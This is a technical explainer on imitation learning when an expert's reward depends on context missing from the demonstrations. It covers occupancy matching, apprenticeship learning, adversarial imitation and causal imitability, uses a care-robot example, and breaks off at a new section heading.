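# Imitation learning when the expert's reward depends on context the learner cannot observe

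## The problem: an expert who knows something the data leave out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns to act from recordings of an expert, a person or machine that already acts well. The expert acts to earn a reward, which is a numerical score for how good each action is. The learner sees the expert's actions but not the scores. Engineers use imitation learning for tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to score, such as physical care.

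Suppose a carer shows a robot how to wash patients' arms. After years of looking after these patients, the carer knows that half of them want a light touch and half a firm one, and washes each accordingly. Cameras and pressure sensors record the carer's hands, the patient's posture and the force on the skin, but nobody records the patient's preference or name. A robot that studies the recordings will find light strokes in half the sessions and firm strokes in the rest. It can learn to reproduce that mixture exactly, but it cannot tell from the recordings which patients should get which touch.

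The example is simplified, but research groups do collect demonstrations of this sort. In *OpenRoboCare*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 occupational therapists performing 15 care tasks, including bathing, dressing and transfers between bed and wheelchair, over 315 sessions and 19.8 hours. The patients were two manikins, one about four times as heavy as the other, so they had no preferences that the recordings could miss. Real patients do have preferences, and *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies those of assistive robot users with paralysis about how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stand. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have people who care for older adults teach a pair of robot arms household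 tasks over three visits. The carers will choose the tasks on the last visit.

Carers also seem to know more than they write down. Malm, Bielsten and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Monitoring of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Residential Care*, describe how staff in long-term care build up tacit knowledge of residents but document it unevenly. A chart review, *Content and comprehensiveness in the nursing documentation*, found that the files of residents with dementia lacked information such as a life story. Neither study involves robots, so the evidence is indirect, but ordinary care records probably would not give a robotics team the missing preferences.

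Context can be missing from the data for reasons besides poor record-keeping. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, also mention privacy rules, which can force a data owner to remove personal details, and commercial systems, whose engineers keep adding features that older logs lack.

### Contexts, policies and value

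The usual model for this situation is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state picks an action, and the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of such processes that share the same states and actions. A further variable, the context, determines which process applies from the start of an episode to its end. Hallak et al. give the example of diabetes, where a patient's age and sex affect how blood sugar changes but stay fixed while it is being measured.

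Hallak and colleagues advise against treating the context as part of the state, because the enlarged process would split into separate parts with no transitions between them. In imitation learning, a second reason to keep context and state separate is that the recordings contain the state but not the context.

At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context x with probability ρ(x), then a first state from a distribution that may depend on x. At step t the agent observes the state s_t, takes an action a_t and earns a reward r(s_t, a_t, x) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s_t, a_t, x). A policy π(a | s, x) gives the probability of each action in each state and context. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the expert follows an optimal policy and sees x throughout, and that the data contain only the expert's states and actions.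 We assume for now that ρ is the same in the data and when the learned policy is used. It can change between the two, which is called context shift and makes the problem harder.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

v(π) = E[ (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t, x) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying the sum by (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1, like the reward. The imitation gap is the expert's value minus the learner's. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines success as an expected reward no lower than the expert's, or a gap of zero or less. A learner can meet that standard without copying every action the expert takes.

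### Counting what a policy does

Value depends on how often a policy does each thing in each state, and the occupancy measure records exactly that. For a policy π in context x it is

d(s, a | x) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | x),

the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The entries add up to one.

The washing robot gives a small example. Every episode starts at the bedside, where the only action is to reach for the patient's arm. From the next step on the robot is in contact with the arm and at each step wipes it either lightly or firmly. Let γ be 0.9. The reaching step comes first and has weight 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. All later steps together have weight 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the carer's occupancy measure looks like this:

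| State and action | Patient wants a light touch | Patient wants a firm touch | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bedside, reach | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In contact, wipe lightly | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| In contact, wipe firmly | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

To get from occupancy to value, start with a single context. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward. Add up the steps with their discount weights, then collect all the terms that belong to the same pair. The reward r(s, a, x) is common to those terms, and what multiplies it is the occupancy d(s, a | x). So

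v(π | x) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a | x) r(s, a, x).

Suppose reaching earns nothing. For a patient who wants a light touch, a light wipe earns 1 and a firm one 0.2. For a patient who wants a firm touch, a firm wipe earns 0.8 and a light one 0.4, since the arm at least gets clean. The carer's value is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with patients of the light-touch kind and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the others. The value over all patients weights each context by its probability:

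v(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_{s,a} d(s, a | x) r(s, a, x),

which here comes to (0.9 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.81.

That calculation used the two middle columns of the table. The recordings do not show which patients wanted what, so they supply only the last column, the averaged occupancy measure d(s, a) = Σ_x ρ(x) d(s, a | x). This column does not determine the value, because the reward for a light wipe depends on the patient. Its entry for light wipes is 0.45. If all the light wipes went to patients who like them, they contribute 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 to the value; if they all went to the other patients, they contribute 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. Averaging removes the information about which action went with which context. A robot that scrubbed the patients who wanted a light touch and lightly wiped the rest would produce the same last column as the carer, as would a robot that tossed a coin before each session to decide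 which to do.

Without contexts, this problem would not arise. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses an older theorem which states that in an ordinary Markov decision process each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. (Their version omits the factor 1 − γ, which changes only the scale.) Dividing the entry for each action by the total for its state recovers the policy. In the column for light-touch patients this gives 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, so the carer always wipes them lightly, which is correct. The same division in the averaged column gives 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, a policy that wipes lightly half the time whoever the patient is, which the carer never did with anyone.

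### Whether the learner sees the context in use

The context is missing from the recordings, but the robot may or may not be able to observe it later, when it is at work. Results about one of these cases often do not carry over to the other.

Tennenholtz and colleagues study a learner that does see the context in use. On the ward, for example, a nurse might now enter each patient's type on a tablet before the robot starts. The learner still doesn't know how to wash each type of patient, because "wants a light touch" is to it only one of two values of a variable. To learn which way of washing goes with that value, it would need demonstrations labelled with the patient's type or a reward, and it has neither. It can practise in the real environment and find out how each type of patient moves, but it receives no score for whether the patient was content. It could act as the expert did, but it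 cannot tell which of several policies was the expert's.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) examines the case where the learner never sees the context. For instance, a human driver may take in more of a scene than a car's sensors do. The learner's policy is then context-blind and can depend only on the history of states and actions in the current episode. Even complete knowledge of what the expert does in every context would not let the learner act correctly at the first step, because it does not know which context it is in. It may find out as the episode goes on, if the states reveal the context. If a patient pulls back from a firm stroke, for example, the robot can learn something about the context, provided its sensors register the movement.

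Work on causal inference describes both situations as cases of an unobserved confounder, a variable missing from the data that influences both the expert's actions and other parts of the process. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) separates the variables that nobody observes from those that only the expert observes, and treats the latter as additional confounders for the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) splits the hidden variable similarly. Its reward depends only on the part the expert can see, and the other part acts as noise on states and actions. A context, as the term is used here, belongs entirely to the part the expert sees. The preference's absence from the recordings matters because the carer knew the preference and acted on it.

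### Whether the context changes rewards or dynamics

A context can change the reward for an action, what happens after it, or both. Tennenholtz and colleagues built a test environment in which these two effects are easy to distinguish. An agent moves about a 15 by 15 grid, and its state is its row and column. The context fixes the positions of the walls, a goal worth +1 and a mine worth −1. Moving a wall changes the dynamics, because the same step then leads to a different square, while moving the goal changes the reward for reaching a given square.

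Patients differ in both their dynamics and their preferences. Tennenholtz and colleagues ran their care experiments in *Assistive Gym*, a simulator by Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019). Some simulated patients have a tremor that shakes the head or arm by up to 20 degrees, and others have weak joints, with as little as a quarter of the normal strength. These impairments change the dynamics by changing how the patient's body moves. The reward represents preferences by subtracting weighted penalties from the task score, such as penalties for moving fast, pressing with more than 10 newtons or spilling food on the patient. Erickson and colleagues use the same weights for every patient. Tennenholtz and colleagues draw new weights for each patient, by default within ten per cent of the originals, so their patients mostly agree about what good care is and disagree far less than the patients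 in the washing example.

Much of the theory lets either the rewards or the dynamics vary with context, but not both. Hallak and colleagues define the general model but assume in their analysis that rewards are the same in every context. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) makes the same assumption, and a context there may be the random seed that generates a game level or one of a set of houses. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022), a hidden context selects the rewards for each episode, while the dynamics stay the same.

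Imitation is harder when rewards vary with the hidden context than when only the dynamics do. If only the dynamics vary, each row of the occupancy table has a single reward, so the averaged column is enough to compute the value. Varying dynamics also leave evidence in the data, such as a tremor in the recorded movement of the patient's arm, so the learner has some chance of working out which patients had one. A preference that affects just the reward shows up only in the carer's choice of pressure, and the learner cannot interpret that choice without already knowing the preference.

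### The question

Many imitation methods try to make the learner's occupancy measure match the expert's. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still presents imitation this way and treats how to measure the mismatch as the main design choice. With unlimited data and no error, such a method gives the learner a matching policy, meaning one whose occupancy measure, averaged over contexts, equals the expert's. The carer's policy is trivially a matching policy, and so is the policy of the robot that reverses the pairing. How much the values of two matching policies can differ depends on how much the reward varies with the context. For rewards that vary only a little, Tennenholtz and colleagues proved a bound on the loss.

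## 2004 to 2016: matching an expert without knowing the reward

A much older paper on a different problem, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), has a bound of almost the same form. It starts from the difficulty of writing down a reward for driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive and could list these factors, but they were not confident they could say how much each should count against the others. They therefore assumed that the learner knows what the reward depends on and lacks only the weights.

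### Reward as a weighted sum

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can compute from the state, such as whether the car has just hit another one. With k features φ_1 to φ_k, the reward is

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + w_k φ_k(s, a).

The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. (Abbeel and Ng use features of the state alone and remark that including the action causes no extra difficulty.)

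The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature along the way:

μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ].

The reward is a weighted sum, so the value is too: V(π) = w · μ(π). Here V is the discounted sum without the factor (1 − γ), so it equals 1/(1 − γ) times the scaled value v.

Feature expectations summarise the occupancy measure, reducing a large table to k numbers. Multiplying μ(π) by (1 − γ) gives Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a), the average of each feature under the occupancy measure. If the washing robot has one feature for contact with the arm and another for wiping lightly, the carer's averaged column gives 0.9 and 0.45. With γ at 0.9, the raw sums are 9 and 4.5.

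Suppose now that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance τ of the expert's, μ_E. Then

|V(π_E) − V(π)| = |w · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ τ.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. The bound holds for every admissible w, so a learner that matches the expert's features to within τ also matches the expert's value to within τ, without needing to find the expert's true weights.

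### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy by guessing rewards and correcting the guesses:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is τ or less.
4. Otherwise run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

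Each policy is a point in a k-dimensional space, and each pass adds a point in the direction where the expert still does better. When the loop stops, some mixture of the points lies within τ of the expert's point. A mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough. To carry out the mixture, the learner draws one policy from the list at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, much as the coin-tossing robot does. Alternatively, a person can pick a policy from the list that behaves acceptably.

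Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights it produces need not be the expert's. Richer data on behaviour do not remove this problem. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), even a perfect match of occupancy measures is not enough to infer the reward.

As long as the distance to the expert exceeds τ, each pass shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion. The number of passes is therefore at most of order

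k / ((1 − γ)² τ²) · log( k / ((1 − γ) τ) ).

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E from a limited number m of recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ the result is still within τ of the expert if

m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)² τ²) · log(2k / δ).

Neither formula depends on the number of states, which is the main advantage of using features. The second is very conservative, however. With 64 features, a tolerance of 0.05 on values scaled from 0 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 400,000 recordings.

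Abbeel and Ng's own experiment needed far fewer. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares, with one feature per block to show whether the agent was inside it. Each block had a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each attempt had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move.

The experiments compared the matching algorithm with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's actions in every square where the recordings showed them, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule across each block, either reproducing the expert's mix of actions there or always taking the most common one. The matching algorithm came close to the expert's value after only a few recordings. The block rules never did, because a good route may need different actions within a block. Specifying in advance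 which blocks carried rewards further reduced the number of recordings the matching algorithm needed.

This was a favourable test because the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features. Abbeel and Ng also considered the case where it is not.

### What a missing feature costs

Write the true reward as

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + ε(s, a),

where the residual ε(s, a) is the part that the features miss, and let ‖ε‖ be its largest absolute value. Abbeel and Ng remark, without giving a proof, that their algorithm then does worse than the expert by no more than order ‖ε‖.

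The proof takes a few lines. Let the learner match the expert's feature expectations exactly, and write d_E and d for the two occupancy measures. On the scaled version of value,

v(π_E) − v(π) = (1 − γ) w · (μ_E − μ(π)) + Σ d_E(s, a) ε(s, a) − Σ d(s, a) ε(s, a).

The first term is zero because the features match. Each of the two sums is an average of the residual, since the entries of an occupancy measure add up to one, so each lies between −‖ε‖ and ‖ε‖. Their difference is at most 2‖ε‖. Hence

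|v(π_E) − v(π)| ≤ 2‖ε‖ and |V(π_E) − V(π)| ≤ 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

If the learner matches the features only to within τ, the second bound increases by τ and the first by (1 − γ)τ.

The "order of" in the original remark omits the factor 1/(1 − γ), which can be large. When γ is 0.99, the constant in the second bound is 200, so a residual of 0.01 may lower the raw sum of rewards by 2 points out of a possible 100. On the scaled version, the same loss is 0.02.

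The learner matches features without using the weights w, so the bound holds for every admissible way of dividing the reward into a weighted sum of features and a residual. The division with the smallest residual gives the best bound, even if nobody knows which division that is.

The loss can be nearly as large as the bound allows. Suppose every patient on a ward wants a light touch, so that a light wipe always earns 1 and a firm one 0.2, and the designers supplied a single feature, contact with the arm. The best weight for it is 0.6, which leaves a residual of +0.4 for light wipes and −0.4 for firm ones. The carer always wipes lightly and gets a value of 0.9. A robot that always wipes firmly spends just as much time in contact, so it matches the feature, but its value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This is a loss of 0.72, compared with the bound of 0.8. The difference comes from the reaching step,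 where the residual is zero.

The designers can fix this by adding the feature for light wiping. The reward then equals 0.2 times contact plus 0.8 times light wiping, so the residual is zero, and a robot that matches both features has to wipe lightly all the time. The 2021 bound deals with missing context instead of missing features, and designers cannot fix missing context by adding a feature. If half the patients want a firm touch and the recordings do not show which patients, no feature computed from the recorded states and actions can distinguish a welcome light wipe from an unwelcome one.

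### Imitation as a game

Matching also ties the learner to the expert's faults. The 2004 guarantee is two-sided: the learner does almost as well as the expert and almost as badly. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by treating the problem as a game between the learner, who chooses a policy ψ (possibly a mixture), and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the weights. The learner wants to maximise its lead over the expert and the opponent wants to minimise it:

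max over ψ, min over w, of w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E.

In this version the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The designers must therefore know whether each feature is good or bad, for example that speed is good and collisions are bad, but they do not need to know how much each one matters.

Some mixture of policies always does at least as well as the expert under every allowed weighting. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses the weighting first. The learner would then know the reward and could respond with an optimal policy for it, which is no worse than the expert's. Sometimes a mixture does strictly better than the expert under every allowed weighting.

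To find it, Syed and Schapire keep a weight on each feature. In every round they compute the best policy for the current weights, then reduce the weights of the features on which that policy does well relative to the expert. The features on which it falls short then have more influence on the next policy. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the 2004 algorithm. Their theorem also has an explicit term for the loss from missing features, 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable residual, which agrees with the derivation above.

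Both algorithms were tested in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass, and its rates per second were 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road. The 2004 algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. The game algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures.

That improvement came from the designers' knowledge that collisions are bad, which this expert did not demonstrate. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negative. When every feature has its negative in the list, the algorithm can no longer guarantee any lead over the expert and goes back to mimicking it. Any departure from the expert's feature expectations that gains under one set of weights loses under the opposite set, so matching is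 the safe choice for a learner that knows nothing about what the reward favours.

### From chosen features to the full occupancy measure

All of these results require someone to choose good features. To avoid that choice, Ho and Ermon let the opponent use any reward function of state and action. The earlier methods are special cases of their framework in which the opponent chooses from a smaller set of rewards. Abbeel and Ng had already noted the extreme case of one feature for every state-action pair, which makes any such reward a weighted sum of the features. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, up to scale.

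Matching the full occupancy measure protects the learner against every reward of this kind, because a policy affects the value only through d. Nothing less gives the same protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst one for the learner pays 1 on every pair that the expert visits more often than the learner and 0 on all others. The learner's loss under it is

½ Σ |d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)|,

which is zero only if the two measures agree everywhere. States that the expert never reaches are an exception of a harmless sort. A theorem in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) makes explicit that equal occupancy measures force equal policies only on the states that the policies visit, and a single learner that matches the expert never visits the others.

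Exact matching is a poor goal when recordings are few, however. In a large environment most state-action pairs never occur in the data, and a learner that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise a smoother measure of the mismatch, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimate it with a second neural network called a discriminator. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, repeats these steps:

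1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
2. Train the discriminator to give outputs near 1 for the learner's pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy towards pairs with low outputs, in other words those that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

With unlimited data, the optimal discriminator outputs d(s, a) / (d(s, a) + d_E(s, a)). When the occupancy measures d and d_E are equal, this is one half for every state-action pair that occurs, and the policy cannot improve further.

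Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. Their experts were policies trained on the true reward. The learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid task it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which predicts the expert's action from the state, stayed below about 60 per cent on that task, although it needed less data than the adversarial method on a robot-arm reaching task. Methods using the reward classes of 2004 and 2007 did worse than random actions on one of the harder walking tasks, so it seems to have helped that the adversarial method did not rely on chosen features. The adversarial method needed a great deal of practice in the simulator, about as much as training the experts from reward had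 taken.

Recent theory has mostly refined these results. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) shows that fewer demonstrations are enough when the expert's total reward varies little from episode to episode. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who can ask the expert for advice in the states the learner reaches can match the expert's value without matching the expert's occupancy measure.

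### What the guarantee takes for granted

"Every reward" in these results means every function of state and action. Li and colleagues and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) both formally assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of such functions. This is reasonable if the recorded state contains everything the expert's reward depends on, but it fails if the expert also responds to something unrecorded. In that case, adding more functions of state and action to the class does not help.

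Abbeel and Ng's second experiment shows how easy the assumption is to miss. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned a policy for each that looked like the original. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all else. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was colliding with one about 12 per cent of the time. These were in effect experts with opposite rewards, and the method worked because Abbeel and Ng kept their recordings apart. If they had pooled equal amounts of nice and nasty driving without labels, the algorithm's target would have been a collision rate of about 6 per cent. A policy that hit cars half as often as the nasty driver on every trip could have met that target without suiting either driver.

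The discriminator has the same limitation, since its only inputs are the state and the action. On the ward with both kinds of patient, even with unlimited recordings, the best discriminator returns one half at every visited state-action pair, both for the coin-tossing robot and for the robot that gives every patient the wrong touch. The coin-tossing robot's value is 0.54 and the other robot's is 0.27, while the carer's is 0.81.

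## 2020 to 2021: hidden context can make good and bad policies look the same

In *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, the causal inference researchers Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) found an exact condition for when failures of this kind are avoidable in the case of a single decision. In their main example, a program has to learn from drone footage of motorway traffic how a driver speeds up and slows down behind another car. The footage, shot from above, shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver also responds to.

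*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a driver who makes one choice, whether to accelerate. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver accelerates if its tail light is off and holds back if it is on, which always earns a reward of 1. A learner that cannot see the light and copies how often the driver accelerates will do so at random half the time, earning 0.5 on average. No policy that ignores the light does better, because either action is right only half the time.

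### When an expert is imitable

Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences but does not show how strong the influences are. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can use the recorded variables to compute a policy that yields the same distribution of rewards as the expert's. The policy may use only what the learner can observe when it acts, and the method of computing it must work in every model that fits the diagram.

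The test for this is to delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the reward cannot be an effect of the action. The learner needs a set of observable variables that blocks all these connections, so that once it knows their values, the expert's choice gives no further information about what else affects the reward. If such a set exists, the learner succeeds by copying how often the expert takes each action for each setting of those variables. Zhang and colleagues prove that without such a set, the expert's performance is not imitable.

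The tail-light example fails the test because the light influences both the driver's action and the reward, and nothing in the footage blocks that connection. The example would pass if the driver still responded to the light but the reward depended only on the acceleration and on the positions and speeds in the footage. Part of the driver's behaviour would still look random to the learner, but the learner could earn the same average reward by copying how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation.

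Observing more can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues modified the motorway data by adding a car in the left lane, whose braking depends on the tail light and on the weather, which also affects the reward. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the distribution of the driver's reward almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. When the learner also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.29. The left car may brake because of the tail light or the weather, so among recordings in which it brakes, the driver's response to the light is correlated with the weather, and the learner cannot reproduce that correlation.

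Imitability and identifiability can each hold without the other. A quantity is identifiable if the available data would determine it, given unlimited samples and computing power. When the recordings omit the reward, the expected reward of a policy is not identifiable, yet a learner that sees everything the expert sees can still match the expert by copying. In one of Zhang and colleagues' diagrams, the recordings include the reward, and the expected reward of every policy is identifiable. But in one model that fits this diagram, the expert always earns 1 and no policy available to the learner earns more than 0.5 on average.

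Imitation is sometimes possible even when a problem fails the test, because the test ignores the frequencies in the recordings. In another example, the expert earns the reward 82 per cent of the time, and it can be calculated from the recorded frequencies that a learner who always takes the same action does equally well. When rewards are not recorded, that calculation is unavailable, so Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable that carries the action's whole effect on the reward and try to reproduce that variable's distribution. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) examines another kind of extra knowledge, namely that some variables are independent of each other only when a further variable takes certain values.

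*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a condition for episodes with several decisions that is again necessary and sufficient. The learner checks each action on a diagram in which its own policy already controls the later actions. This becomes impractical over a thousand steps, so *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* limits the check to a sliding window of fixed size. In one of its tasks, a simulated ant-like robot must cross a maze, and the strict condition fails because the learner cannot observe which way the robot is facing. Across all the tasks, the paper's new algorithms still reached 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. Methods that used every recorded variable, including a compass that the wind disturbs, almost never succeeded.

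A yes-or-no test cannot predict this kind of partial success. The ward diagram has an arrow from the patient's preference to the reward no matter how much patients care about the touch, so a robot that cannot observe the preference fails the test even when patients hardly care.

### An expert and its opposite

The tail-light learner fails because it cannot see the light when it acts. The learner that Tennenholtz and colleagues study sees the context when it acts, but their three-state example shows that it can still fail, even if it knows exactly how each action changes the state in each context.

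Every episode starts in state A. The agent moves to B or C and stays there for the rest of the episode. Two contexts, x₁ and x₂, are equally likely. In x₁, state B gives a reward of 1 at every step and C gives none; in x₂, the rewards are swapped. The expert sees the context and always goes to the state with the reward. The opposite policy also sees the context but always goes to the state with no reward.

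The start has weight 1 − γ and all later steps together have weight γ, as in the washing example. The occupancy measures are:

| State and action | Expert in x₁ | Expert in x₂ | Expert, averaged | Opposite in x₁ | Opposite in x₂ | Opposite, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, go to B | 1 − γ | 0 | (1 − γ)/2 | 0 | 1 − γ | (1 − γ)/2 |
| In A, go to C | 0 | 1 − γ | (1 − γ)/2 | 1 − γ | 0 | (1 − γ)/2 |
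| In B, stay | γ | 0 | γ/2 | 0 | γ | γ/2 |
| In C, stay | 0 | γ | γ/2 | γ | 0 | γ/2 |

The two averaged columns are the same. The expert collects 1 at every step after the first, so its value is

v(π_E) = ½ · γ · 1 + ½ · γ · 1 = γ.

The opposite policy never reaches the state that pays, and its value is 0. No policy could do worse. (The reward here depends on the context about as strongly as it can: the best context-free reward is wrong by ½ in both B and C.)

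Recordings of whole episodes do not distinguish the two policies either. Under both, half the episodes go from A to B and stay there, and half go from A to C and stay there. The learner could rule out the opposite policy if it knew which state is rewarded in each context, but it does not know the reward. If the rewards were swapped, the opposite policy would be the expert's, and the recordings would look the same.

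The learner would do no worse here without the demonstrations. Any policy's values under the true reward and the reversed reward add up to γ, because after the first step the agent is always in a state that gives a reward under exactly one of them. A learner that cannot tell which reward is true therefore cannot guarantee more than γ/2. It can guarantee that much without the demonstrations by always going to B.

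This tie arises only when the two contexts are equally common. Suppose instead that x₁ has probability 0.7, and that the learner knows this and knows that the recordings had the same mix. The expert then goes to B in 70 per cent of episodes, but the opposite policy would do so in only 30 per cent, so it no longer matches the recordings. Among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state and context, only the expert's choice at A now matches them.

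Policies that randomise can still match the expert's averages. For example, suppose a policy always goes to B in x₂ and goes there with probability 4/7 in x₁. Its overall rate of going to B is 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same as the expert's, but its value is only 0.4γ. An adversarial imitation method that checks only the averaged occupancy measure could learn this policy. A learner that also knows the expert never randomises can exclude it.

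### The set of matching policies

Tennenholtz and colleagues define the set of all deterministic matching policies and write it Υ. (They call it the ambiguity set.) Their Theorem 1 assumes that the mix of contexts is the same in the recordings and in use. It then makes two claims about any member π₀ of the set:

- A learner that started from π₀'s averaged occupancy measure instead of the expert's would arrive at the same set.
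- If π₀ differs from the expert's policy, there is a reward function for which π₀ is optimal and the expert's policy is not.

The first claim follows directly because every member has the expert's averaged occupancy measure, so a policy that matches one member matches them all.

For the second, define a reward that pays for copying π₀:

r₀(s, a, x) = 1 if a is the action that π₀ takes in state s and context x, and 0 otherwise.

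The policy π₀ earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1, the highest possible. Any policy that sometimes takes a different action in a state it reaches earns 0 at those steps, so its value is below 1. So π₀ is the only optimal policy, apart from choices in states it never reaches.

Together, these claims mean that the learner cannot rule out any policy in Υ by comparing occupancy measures, because each could be the policy of an optimal expert whose demonstrations have the same averaged occupancy measure.

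The proof relies on the reward being completely unknown. On the ward, r₀ might reward the robot for scrubbing the patients who asked for a light touch. Any designer would reject that reward, and a learner with the designer's knowledge could reject the policy too. Knowing what the labels mean provides information about the reward, much like Syed and Schapire's assumption that designers know which features are good. Theorem 1 assumes the learner has no such knowledge.

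The definition of Υ also leaves out some of the information in the recordings. It uses only the frequencies of state-action pairs, while a recording shows which actions occurred together in one episode. Suppose the carer washes the left arm and then the right, using a light touch on both arms for the half of patients who want one and a firm touch on both for the rest. Another policy washes the first group lightly on the left and firmly on the right, and does the reverse for the second group. This policy has the same averaged occupancy measure, so it belongs to Υ. But it changes pressure between arms in every session, which the carer never does, so the recordings rule it out. The recordings are still consistent with a policy that uses a firm touch on both arms for the patients who want a light one, and a light touch on both arms for the others.

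Complete recordings are more useful when the context changes the dynamics. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) shows that the right policy can become identifiable if each episode revisits its states often enough. The learner counts transitions and actions within each recording to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy for that episode. Later it gives most weight to the recordings whose dynamics best match its current experience. This could work well for a patient with a tremor, but it cannot work for a preference that leaves the dynamics unchanged, because every recording then matches the robot's experience equally well.

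Tennenholtz and colleagues also suggest recovering the missing contexts from the recordings. When the mix of contexts is the same in the recordings and in the learner's environment, their condition is that under every matching policy, each trajectory points to some context with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can check this by practising. As written, the condition has a gap because it lets the same trajectory point to different contexts under different policies. In the three-state example, a trip to B reveals x₁ with certainty if the expert made it, and x₂ with certainty if the opposite policy did. The condition holds with δ = 0, but the learner still cannot label a single recording. The condition would also have to require all the matching policies to point to the same context for each trajectory.

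Even without hidden context, behaviour alone does not determine the expert's reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study experts whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine such an expert's reward up to a constant. A learner that only has to imitate can copy the policy without knowing the reward, but when the context is hidden, the policy may not be identifiable either.

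### Averaging over the candidates

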